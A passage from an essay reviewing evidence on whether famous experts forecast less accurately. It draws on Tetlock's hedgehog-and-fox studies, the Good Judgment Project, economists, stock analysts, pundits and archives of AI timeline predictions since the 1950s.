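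The evidence that famous experts were overconfident is stronger. Tetlock wrote that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight. He also reported that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28).

Famous experts could be more overconfident without being much less accurate overall, because overconfidence affects calibration more directly than discrimination. An expert who says 95% for events that happen and 60% for events that don't is badly calibrated, but still gives higher probabilities to the events that happen. A reader who knew about the exaggeration could correct for it by moving the expert's probabilities toward 50%.

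These correlations also don't show whether fame makes people overconfident. Tetlock thought causation ran in both directions, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also be keener to attract attention. The publisher's summary of *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2017) makes a more careful claim than most journalists do. It contrasts good judgment with the qualities the media value in commentators, such as single-minded determination, and many obscure people have those qualities too.

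### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock used a questionnaire about how experts thought to place each one on a scale from hedgehog to fox. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock describes hedgehogs as people who extend one big idea into new areas, are impatient with those who "do not get it", and already consider themselves good forecasters. Foxes distrust grand schemes, piece together information from different sources, and are unsure of their own forecasts and of whether politics is predictable at all.

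A later version of the scale summarized the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's essay on the hedgehog, who "knows one big thing", and the fox, who knows many small things and improvises explanations case by case. Its only question was which animal respondents resembled more when making predictions.

Thinking style was more strongly related to accuracy than anything else Tetlock examined, and the relationship was significant at the 1% level. In the table above, foxes scored 0.04 higher than hedgehogs, which is four times the gap between the average expert and the chimp. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, so their advantage did not come only from caution. The average fox still did worse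 than someone who extended each country's recent trend.

The experts' beliefs mattered less than their thinking style. Accuracy was not significantly related to being on the left or the right, and was only weakly related to optimism about human potential. Moderates generally did somewhat better than extremists, mostly because extreme hedgehogs did so badly. Among foxes, being extreme made little difference.

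Tetlock's scale sorts experts into hedgehogs and foxes by how they reason, so a specialist can be either, although RealClearWire treats hedgehogs as "the deep experts" and foxes as generalists. Foxes were more accurate in their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs were less accurate in theirs. Hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs used their knowledge selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions.

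AI researchers who have spent their careers on one theory of intelligence might be in the same position when they predict what AI will do in ten years. But Tetlock studied political experts, whose field usually changes more slowly than AI. Also, someone whose one big idea turns out to be right will forecast well.

The scale also relies on self-reports, and people may not know how they think or may prefer to sound open-minded. The blogger at Overcoming Bias took a version of the test after reading the book and scored as a weak hedgehog, but admitted that it was hard to be unbiased when he already knew that foxes did better. Most of Tetlock's experts answered before anyone had published that result, so they had less reason to slant their answers. Careless or flattering answers would also usually weaken a real relationship between thinking style and accuracy, so they are unlikely to have produced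 the one Tetlock found.

It is harder to tell whether thinking like a fox causes better forecasts. Tetlock could not assign experts to be foxes, and foxes may differ from hedgehogs in other ways, such as how much effort they put into each answer. In one experiment, he had experts consider several alternative scenarios before forecasting. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores stayed the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate, because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities. Encouraging people to consider more possibilities can therefore make their forecasts worse, even though people who habitually do so forecast better.

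Kokotajlo adds that Tetlock still finds hedgehogs useful because they work out detailed theories and raise questions that foxes can evaluate and combine with other evidence. A hedgehog's forecast can therefore be worth reading even for people who forecast more accurately.

### Fame among experts with the same style

Because balanced thinkers were less often in the limelight, some of the weak relationship between fame and accuracy probably came from thinking style. How much is left depends on three correlations. If *r*<sub>FA</sub> is the correlation between fame and accuracy, *r*<sub>SA</sub> the one between style and accuracy, and *r*<sub>FS</sub> the one between fame and style, the correlation between fame and accuracy with style held constant is

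(*r*<sub>FA</sub> − *r*<sub>SA</sub> · *r*<sub>FS</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>SA</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>FS</sub>²)).

Tetlock's figure for balanced thinkers suggests that the correlation between fame and a foxlike style, *r*<sub>FS</sub>, was about −0.28, although balance is only one part of being a fox. Suppose the correlation between style and accuracy was 0.30, an invented but plausible value. If the correlation between fame and accuracy was −0.12, the strongest negative value that would not have been statistically significant, holding style constant shrinks it to about −0.04. If the original correlation was −0.06, holding style constant makes it slightly positive.

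Tetlock's study therefore gives no good reason to think that a famous fox forecasts worse than an obscure one, though 284 experts are too few to rule out a small difference. By the same calculation, if balanced thinking were the only link between fame and overconfidence, their correlation would be about 0.37 × 0.28, or 0.10. A stronger correlation would mean that they were also connected in some other way, perhaps because attention itself makes people surer of their opinions.

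### What predicted accuracy in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, tested thinking style on many more forecasts. It was one of five university-based teams in a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015) analyzed two years of forecasts by 743 volunteers, who answered an average of 121 questions each. The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. The study did not measure fame, so its results apply only to the other traits.

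These forecasters clearly beat chance. Their average Brier score was 0.30, whereas assigning equal probabilities to every outcome would have scored 0.53. (This version of the score adds the errors for all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.) They were on the right side of 50% on three-quarters of the days on which they had a forecast. The agency had tried to choose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, so forecasters can beat chance even on hard questions. But the questions stayed open for an average of only 109 days, and events a few months away are usually easier to predict than those several years away.

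The table lists each trait's correlation with the Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. A negative correlation means that people with more of the trait were more accurate.

| Trait, condition or behavior | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (updating) | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Intelligence (combined tests) | −0.22 |
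| Political knowledge (combined tests) | −0.22 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Active open-mindedness | −0.10 |
| Calling oneself a hedgehog | 0.09 |
| Need for quick, definite answers | 0.03 |

Answers to the hedgehog question were related to accuracy in the direction Tetlock would have expected, but the relationship was tiny, and Mellers and colleagues did not count it as significant. They did count the relationship between accuracy and active open-mindedness, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own beliefs, as significant. However, the two correlations are almost the same size, and with 743 people the hedgehog correlation of 0.09 would ordinarily be significant at the 5% level too. The data suggest that both traits have a small effect that is hard to measure with a questionnaire, rather than that open-mindedness matters and being a fox doesn't.

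Thinking style may have predicted so much less here than in Tetlock's book for several reasons. One question is a cruder measure than a full questionnaire. By 2011 some volunteers may also have read that foxes forecast better. The short-term questions gave hedgehogs little chance to make the long-term forecasts in their own fields on which they had done worst. The original study may also have overstated the effect. The average rating can't show how fox-like the volunteers were, because Mellers and colleagues describe a five-point scale but list a maximum score of 6.

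Updating had the strongest relationship with accuracy, partly because later forecasts can use more information. A person who revises a forecast the week before an election knows more than one who answered in the spring and never updated it. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared. Updating is still relevant to public figures, because someone who makes a prediction in an interview and then defends it for years doesn't benefit from later information.

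Intelligence may have mattered less as forecasters gained practice. The correlation between forecasting error and scores on a pattern-recognition test was −0.22 on the first 50 questions and −0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues expected the correlation to weaken if practice helps people catch up, though the later questions may also have rewarded different skills. Forecasters who answered more questions were not more accurate.

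The evidence that training and teamwork improve forecasts is stronger than the evidence for any personality trait, because the project randomly assigned people to training and to teams. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. The training covered base rates, averaging and common biases, so it taught some of the habits Tetlock had seen in foxes.

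Past accuracy also predicted future accuracy well. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) compares past performance with psychological tests as predictors of accuracy. The tests were useful when forecasters had answered few questions, but past performance became the better predictor as results accumulated.

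## Financial analysts, economists and television commentators

Tetlock's experts made their forecasts anonymously, but economists and stock analysts make theirs under their own names, and anyone can check most of these forecasts against published figures within about a year. Their records therefore help show whether the weak link between fame and accuracy among political experts also exists when forecasts can affect a forecaster's public reputation.

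### Economists who predicted extreme outcomes

Every six months in the early 2000s, *The Wall Street Journal* asked roughly 50 economists to predict inflation, unemployment and other figures. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 to test whether economists who foresee unusual outcomes are better forecasters in general.

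*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) explains that a forecast counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. This definition included some fairly ordinary disagreements, such as a forecast of 2.5% inflation when the average forecast was 2%. That forecast succeeded if actual inflation also passed 2.4%.

Economists who made more successful extreme forecasts had larger errors overall. The correlation was 0.53, according to a review on the finance site Daily Speculations. Denrell said in an interview (*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, 2013) that the economist with the most successes, six, missed the actual figures by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Those closest to conventional wisdom did best.

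A correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28% of the variation in errors, whereas fame probably accounted for less than 1.5% among Tetlock's experts. But in the survey, Denrell and Fang counted successful extreme forecasts rather than media mentions. Their evidence for a link to fame comes mainly from laboratory experiments, in which people remembered extreme predictions that came true even though those who made them were on average the worst predictors.

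An invented example shows how correct calls can be a sign of poor judgment. Suppose recessions begin in 10 of every 100 years. A warning sign appears before 6 of those 10 recessions, but also in 18 of the 90 ordinary years, so the chance of a recession after a warning is 6 in 24, or 25%. A careful economist who has to name the more likely outcome never predicts a recession, while an excitable one predicts one after every warning and correctly calls 6 of the 10.

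A third economist has better data, with a warning sign that appears before 9 of the 10 recessions and in only 6 ordinary years. A recession follows this warning 9 times in 15, or 60% of the time, so it makes sense to predict one.

| Economist | Recessions predicted | Recessions missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, ordinary data | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Excitable, ordinary data | 6 | 4 | 18 | 22 |
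| Careful, better data | 9 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The excitable economist ignores the base rate, which is how rarely recessions happen, and makes more than twice as many errors as the careful economist with the same data. A television producer who remembers only the correct recession calls will still prefer the excitable one.

The third economist also made many correct calls but had the best record. A successful extreme forecast can come from overreacting to information or from having better information. Economists in the *Journal*'s survey mostly used the same public statistics, so few of them could have known much more than the others. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang attributes such forecasts to overreaction, and Bordalo and colleagues' evidence that professional forecasters overreact to news supports her explanation.

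Heads of AI companies have private information, so a correct bold forecast from one of them is better evidence of skill than the same forecast from an economist in the survey. To tell whether a forecaster is well informed or just excitable, an observer has to count false alarms. In the example, 75% of the excitable economist's predictions of a recession were wrong, compared with 40% of the well-informed economist's.

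The reviewer at Daily Speculations objects that the correlation is partly built in, because people who make many extreme forecasts will have larger errors. That is true, but it is also Denrell and Fang's point, since someone who knows only about a forecaster's successes should still expect larger errors on average. The reviewer's complaint about the short period is more serious. Three years of half-yearly surveys provide only about seven rounds, and everyone in a round is predicting the same economy, so a different few years might have favored different economists.

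Denrell and Fang's best-known example is Sung Won Sohn, then the head of a bank. After visiting a California company that couldn't make enough $250 jeans to meet demand, he decided that consumers had money to spend and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation in 2005. He came first in the survey, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings. The Wall Street Journal later congratulated him and four other economists on forecasts they made in January 2024. Luck could explain this, since someone who entered a 50-person contest every year would finish in the top five about once a decade by chance alone.

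Keohane also discusses the economist Nouriel Roubini, who warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a recession and became famous when both happened. In January 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year near $80. That March he predicted that the S&P 500 stock index would fall below 600, but it finished the year above 1,115. Keohane chose these errors to illustrate his argument, so they don't show how often Roubini was wrong.

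### Experience and academic standing

Forecasters may also become bolder as their careers advance. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Lamont tested this with forecasts from *Business Week*. He reasoned that if economists cared only about accuracy, their age shouldn't affect how far their forecasts were from the consensus. If they also cared about reputation, they might take risks while young and become cautious later, or wait until they were established before making unusual forecasts.

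The University of Chicago Magazine reports that Lamont's sample covered 118 economists and 15 models from 1971 to 1992. For every ten years of experience, economists' forecasts of economic growth, which is often only 2% or 3%, moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus. Twenty years of experience therefore made about as much difference as the 0.45-point gap that Laster and colleagues found between industrial and independent forecasters. Lamont also found that economists became significantly less accurate with experience, because more radical forecasts were generally less accurate.

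*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and contradicted Lamont's results. It attributes the conflict to a difference in the surveys' methods. Anonymity is a likely explanation, since *Business Week* printed forecasters' names and the Philadelphia survey doesn't attach names to individual forecasts. If so, established economists' boldness may come from wanting publicity rather than more extreme beliefs.

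Years of experience are also a poor measure of fame, since many economists work for decades without becoming known outside their firms. Experience may help in some ways. The blogger Gaskell summarizes a study of 16,559 forecasts in which senior economists gave probabilities for ranges, such as growth of 1–2% or 2–3%. They were 53% sure of their chosen range but right less than a quarter of the time. More experienced forecasters were right more often but also more overconfident.

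In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts to predict how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort on a task. Neither citations nor academic rank, both measures of scientific standing, correlated with accuracy. The experts' average forecast beat 96% of the individual forecasts, so a reader would usually have done better to use the average than to rely on one eminent professor. The study covers a single experiment and doesn't measure public attention, but AI researchers' citations may be no better a guide to the accuracy of their forecasts.

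### Star stock analysts

Analysts at brokerages predict companies' earnings and recommend whether to buy or sell their shares. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* publishes an "All-America Research Team" of the best analysts. According to the magazine's *The Disturbing Bias Behind the All America Research Team Vote* (2019), some 4,000 investment professionals choose the team by naming their favorites. The vote does not measure the analysts' accuracy, and critics have called it a beauty pageant.

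The winners may nevertheless forecast better than their colleagues. *Reputation and Performance among Security Analysts* (Stickel, 1992) compared All-Americans with other analysts who had issued forecasts for the same company at the same time. The All-Americans were more accurate and updated their forecasts more often. Share prices rose more after their large upward revisions than after other analysts', so investors appear to have paid attention to who was forecasting. Large downward revisions had about the same effect whoever made them.

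*A stochastic model of superstardom* also attributes selection to skill rather than luck. It tests whether repeat selections follow the Yule distribution, which can arise when early luck makes later success more likely, and finds that they don't. But the skill could be something other than forecasting, such as explaining an industry to clients.

Emery and Li (2009), in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using data on 5,941 analysts from 1993 to 2005. They studied the magazine's team and a separate ranking by *The Wall Street Journal*. The best predictors of selection were mostly measures of recognition. In the year after selection, neither group of stars predicted earnings significantly better than other analysts. The magazine's stars made no better stock recommendations, and the newspaper's stars made significantly worse ones.

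The newspaper's result is surprising because its ranking was based on how well analysts' recommendations had performed. A summary by HKUST (2013), a university in Hong Kong, suggests that the eligibility rules are one reason. Analysts normally had to cover at least five qualifying stocks in an industry, including two of the ten largest, so only 1,370 of more than 4,000 analysts were eligible in 2001. This put analysts at small brokerages at a disadvantage, because they tend to follow small companies. Luck in the ranking year may be another reason.

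Stickel's results may conflict with Emery and Li's partly because the effect is small. *Anatomy of the Financial Analyst Rankings* studied the same two rankings for 1994 to 2001 and found that the magazine's stars were significantly more accurate in the following year, but only by a modest amount. An advantage that small could easily appear in one sample and not in another.

Fang and Yasuda (2014), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, found by contrast that All-Americans' stock recommendations earned up to 0.6% a month (about 7% a year) more than other analysts' after adjusting for risk, using data from 1994 to 2009. Investors needed the recommendations before the public had them to earn that much. Those without early access could earn an extra 0.3% a month, and only by following the buy recommendations of the highest-ranked stars. The All-Americans had an advantage before their election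 as well as afterward, so the title can't have been the only cause.

These results conflict with Emery and Li's finding that the magazine's stars gave no better recommendations. The two studies cover different years, and Fang and Yasuda's largest figure depends on early access. Together, the studies suggest that All-Americans have some skill, but that their title only weakly predicts the accuracy of their next earnings forecast.

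That isn't surprising, since *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More* notes that the investors who vote typically put forecast accuracy and stock picking near the bottom of a dozen or so criteria. Hong and Kubik describe the opposing view of research directors at brokerages, who argue that analysts need a reputation for good forecasts to win business in the long run, even if their pay doesn't directly depend on accuracy. Both could be true if clients drop very inaccurate analysts but choose among the rest for other reasons.

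The title also reflects fame among professional investors, who read analysts' work and can lose money by following bad advice. Reporters don't lose money when an analyst they quoted is wrong, so press coverage could be less closely related to accuracy than the magazine's vote is.

### Columnists and television guests

In 2011 five students at Hamilton College in New York graded famous American commentators on predictions made from September 2007 to December 2008. Their paper, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues), started with a list of 56 people. The list combined 22 of the most widely read newspaper columnists with 36 guests who had appeared at least five times on three Sunday talk shows, and two people were in both groups.

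The students chose people at random from this list, replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions, and ended up with 26 people. They read 20 randomly chosen columns by most columnists and up to 20 transcripts for each television guest. Hamilton College's *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study* reports 472 predictions in total. Two students coded each person's predictions separately and then agreed on a final list.

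They rated wording from 1 ("will not happen") to 5 ("will absolutely happen"), with 3 for a hedge. The main score ignored the strength of the wording:

score = 10 × (correct − wrong) / all predictions, including hedges.

Paul Krugman, the economist and *New York Times* columnist, made 15 correct predictions and one wrong one, and hedged once, so he scored 8.2 (10 × 14/17). Maureen Dowd, also of the *Times*, came second with 7.3. The columnist Cal Thomas came last with −8.7, after one correct prediction and 14 wrong ones.

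The students concluded that six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and there was too little evidence about the other 16. (The college's press release gives different figures, which add up to only 25 people.) But a coin flip is a poor comparison for predictions like Dowd's that many American troops would stay in Iraq for a long time, which she got credit for although it was far more likely than not. In this comparison, the students also counted hedges as failures. Sam Donaldson of ABC was rated "worse than a coin flip" for getting seven of 25 predictions right, but nine of the 25 were hedges. Of the 16 predictions in which he took a side, he got seven right, which is close to what a coin would achieve.

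Daniel (2011), in *Scoring the pundits*, praised the students for checking predictions at all but objected to weighting them equally. A card counter in blackjack loses most hands but still makes money by betting more on the good ones. Similarly, a commentator may be worth following if they hedge on the small things they get wrong and are certain about the large things they get right. A Brier score would give credit for this, but the students would have had to turn words such as "probably" into probabilities.

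Liberals did better than conservatives, and the period probably explains much of the difference. Barack Obama won the presidency in November 2008 and Democrats gained seats in Congress, so Democrats who predicted success for their own side were usually right. Senator Lindsey Graham, a close ally of the defeated candidate John McCain, got 27 of 41 predictions wrong, partly because he predicted a McCain victory in several different ways and each was counted as a separate mistake.

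The students repeated the analysis without predictions about the November election, and liberals still did better. But the 16 months they studied included a financial crisis under a Republican president, which may have made his critics' predictions more likely to come true on other subjects too. HuffPost suggested that the result might have been reversed in the 16 months from September 2009, a period in which Republicans made large gains in Congress. The students were reluctant to generalize beyond 2008.

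Commentators with law degrees also had lower scores, but the students tested nine characteristics on 26 people. In a group that small, nine irrelevant characteristics would explain about 36% of the variation by chance, so the 50% the students reported is weaker evidence than it seems.

The Hamilton study can't show whether fame makes forecasts worse, because everyone in it was famous and it didn't include less-known commentators who predicted the same events. It does show that a large audience doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Krugman and Thomas both had one.

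### When fame follows skill

Denrell contrasts trading stocks with running the 100 meters, where nobody reaches an Olympic final without great ability. Sprinters all run the same distance, the result is known within seconds, and luck has little influence. Forecasting is never that simple, but some kinds are more like sprinting than others.

| Condition | Stock analysts | Economists in surveys | Television commentators | Public AI forecasters |
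|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results arrive within about a year | Yes | Yes | Often | For some capability forecasts |
| Many people answer the same question | Yes | Yes | Rarely | In surveys, but seldom in interviews |
| Accuracy affects income | Somewhat | Somewhat | Very little | Very little |
| Those who confer fame check past records | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

Economists in surveys meet the first two conditions, fast feedback and comparable forecasts, about as well as stock analysts do, so those conditions can't be enough. It also matters whether the people who make forecasters famous use their track records. According to Big Think, the winner of *The Wall Street Journal*'s ranking of economists changes almost every year, and the newspaper wrote about the 2012 winners without mentioning their earlier results. The Cleveland Fed's *Mirror, Mirror, Who's the Best Forecaster of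 Them All* (2007) set six year-ahead forecasts as the minimum for reliably judging an economist's accuracy.

Forecasting tournaments meet the first two conditions by design. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes them as competitions on equal terms that reveal who gives more accurate probabilities on which topics. Someone who becomes well known for doing well in several tournaments has earned that fame through accuracy.

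AI forecasters get fast feedback on test scores or model releases a few months ahead, but slow feedback on AI timelines. Long-range forecasts may also have problems that short-range ones don't. Halperin and Mazlish studied average economic forecasts for 89 countries and found that forecasters revised their forecasts too little when looking up to a year ahead but too much when looking two or more years ahead. If AI forecasters behave similarly, a year of surprising progress could move their long-range dates too far.

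Comparable forecasts are becoming more common. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. But nobody can score the forecasts for 2030 yet. Most of the famous AI forecasters speak in interviews, where they choose their own questions, and their income seldom depends on accuracy.

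AI forecasts also tend to succeed or fail together, as the commentators' election forecasts did in 2008. Someone who expected rapid progress in AI might be right about 20 tests for the same reason, so those 20 successes would be weaker evidence of skill than 20 unrelated ones.

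## Archives of AI timeline predictions since the 1950s

AI researchers began forecasting human-level AI in the 1950s, and the best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic. It can take decades to learn that such a forecast was wrong. To judge whether famous researchers did worse than others, we also need to know what their colleagues expected. The evidence comes from an archive of public statements and from surveys dating back to 1972.

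### Simon, Minsky and their more cautious colleagues

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music of real aesthetic value. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997, 30 years after his deadline. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

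Muehlhauser (2016) looked up many of these predictions in their original context and concluded that later writers often exaggerate them. Just after his twenty-year forecast, Simon said that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He made a bold forecast about what machines would be able to do and a much milder one about their adoption, and people usually quote only the first.

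The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, but he denied saying so and wrote a long rebuttal. The article, by the journalist Brad Darrach, contained errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot crossing the moon on its own, though the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought it would take between four and 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying this is from 1981.

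Other scientists of the time were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, debated McCarthy and Minsky in 1961 and told them he was "not at all converted". Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's reputation was probably stronger than Simon's or Minsky's, so the early record doesn't show that the most eminent scientists were the most optimistic. Shannon's caution is less well known today, perhaps because people find failed predictions more interesting.

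Simon also became more famous after his predictions. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he and Newell shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. Both awards came more than seven years after the deadline for the chess prediction. Citing Simon as a famous forecaster who failed therefore relies partly on fame he didn't have in 1957.

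### How researchers built the archive

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a timeline for human-level AI. Their collection gives a broader view of what forecasters expected than a few famous quotations can. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for the work.

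In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. Armstrong used the middle of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50% probability. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about only partial AI or about superintelligent AI. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgment, because thirty years could be either the expected date or the end of a range. When Armstrong put the data online, he encouraged others to make their own estimates. He also pointed out that he had included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

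*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts later edited the archive using different rules. It removed duplicates, survey results that Wang and Potter had entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that weren't about general AI. After it added a few missing predictions, the dataset had 65. For each prediction, AI Impacts recorded the year by which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not to have arrived, the year by which it was still less likely than not to have arrived, or both. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second.

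Both sets of rules can mislead. Under Armstrong's rules, "within about 100 years" could count as a forecast of 50 years and "in about 100 years" as a forecast of 100, although the speakers probably meant about the same thing. AI Impacts would record "AI will obviously exist before 3000" as a forecast of the year 3000. The median date in the edited archive is 2030 under Armstrong's rules and 2037 under AI Impacts' main rule, so the interpretation of vague phrases alone can shift the median by seven years.

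The archive also draws on a narrow group of people. Muehlhauser found that 18 of the 65 predictions came from futurists who knew one another from mailing lists and correspondence in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel published in 2011 and 2012, mostly on a website that MIRI had created. Only three predictions by individuals date from 1971 to 1992, when most AI researchers had stopped talking about human-level AI as something they might soon build. A search of other circles could have found quite different predictions.

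### Experts, non-experts and past failures

Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting human-level AI, because people usually develop expert judgment where they get quick feedback. Their results seemed to confirm this. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that they had found no sign in the data that experts knew more than anyone else about when AI would arrive.

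The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. They had apparently used a column for how each person reached the prediction. Its label "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, had this label, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

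AI Impacts also sorted people by field. The table gives the results and the shares that Armstrong calculated after Grace found the error.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date (since 2000) | Share 10–25 years ahead (all periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% |

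The groups look different, but they are very small. The 54% for AGI researchers is seven of 13 people. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was only about five years among the most optimistic members of each group, but at least 60 years among the least optimistic.

AGI researchers' earlier predictions could come from greater expertise, the selection of optimists into the field, or excessive hope about their own projects. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, tried to distinguish these explanations by the shape of the predictions. Excessive hope, for example, might shorten every forecast by the same fraction. She found that all three explanations fit the data about equally well. Her results also depend on a colleague's quick sorting of people into groups, and he probably already knew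 some of their predictions. Whatever the reason, a journalist who asks an AGI researcher what "AI experts" expect will probably hear an earlier date than other AI researchers would give, even if none of them is famous.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with past failures. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2012, six of the twelve predictions would have failed: three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one 30-year one. The failed predictions would have an average horizon of about 17 years, compared with 20 for all twelve. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the rest, even if forecasters' habits never change. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two groups looked the same,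 which suggests that recent forecasters behave differently from earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala inferred the opposite.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years ahead, and the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. But all six predictions made before 1980 gave less than the archive's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

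AI Impacts notes that some reasonable beliefs stay the same as time passes, although critics often treat "AI is always 20 years away" as proof that forecasters are guessing. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year will always give it an even chance of arriving within about 23 years. Armstrong and Sotala mention the theory that researchers predict 20 years because it is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong in time. AI Impacts considers the evidence for this weak.

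The archive does not support another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the speaker's expected death. In AI Impacts' version, the correlation between a person's age and the predicted number of years until AI was −0.017, practically zero. This is compatible with Lamont's finding that older economists made bolder forecasts. Older AI researchers could be bolder than their younger colleagues without any correlation between age and date if some gave unusually early dates and others unusually late ones.

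### The 1972 survey

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 answers. About 27% of respondents chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 50 years and 42% chose more than 50.

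The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022, but the choices were coarse. There seems to have been no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years might have rounded up. If the views of people who chose 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50, the median would be about 42 years. That is still much longer than the forecasts in the archive's six early statements, which were all under 30 years.

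Respondents in 1972 were also no more optimistic than later researchers. Of the eleven surveys AI Impacts compared, only two had medians further ahead than Michie's. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which appears to tabulate the same poll, describes machines as "still remote" from human thought.

This suggests that the famous optimists were not typical of their field, but the timing weakens the comparison. Most of the early statements date from before 1971, and by 1972 researchers had seen several projects fail to meet expectations. Some respondents might have agreed with Simon in 1960. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also notes that the article gives few details about the poll's methods and that Michie may not have run it himself.

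### The gap between public statements and surveys

Nobody has added a measure of fame to the archive. Its closest evidence is a comparison between people who chose to speak in public and similar people who answered surveys. The table shows the seven comparisons AI Impacts made.

| People surveyed | Median of similar people's statements | Survey median | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers whom Kruel interviewed, 2011–12 | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
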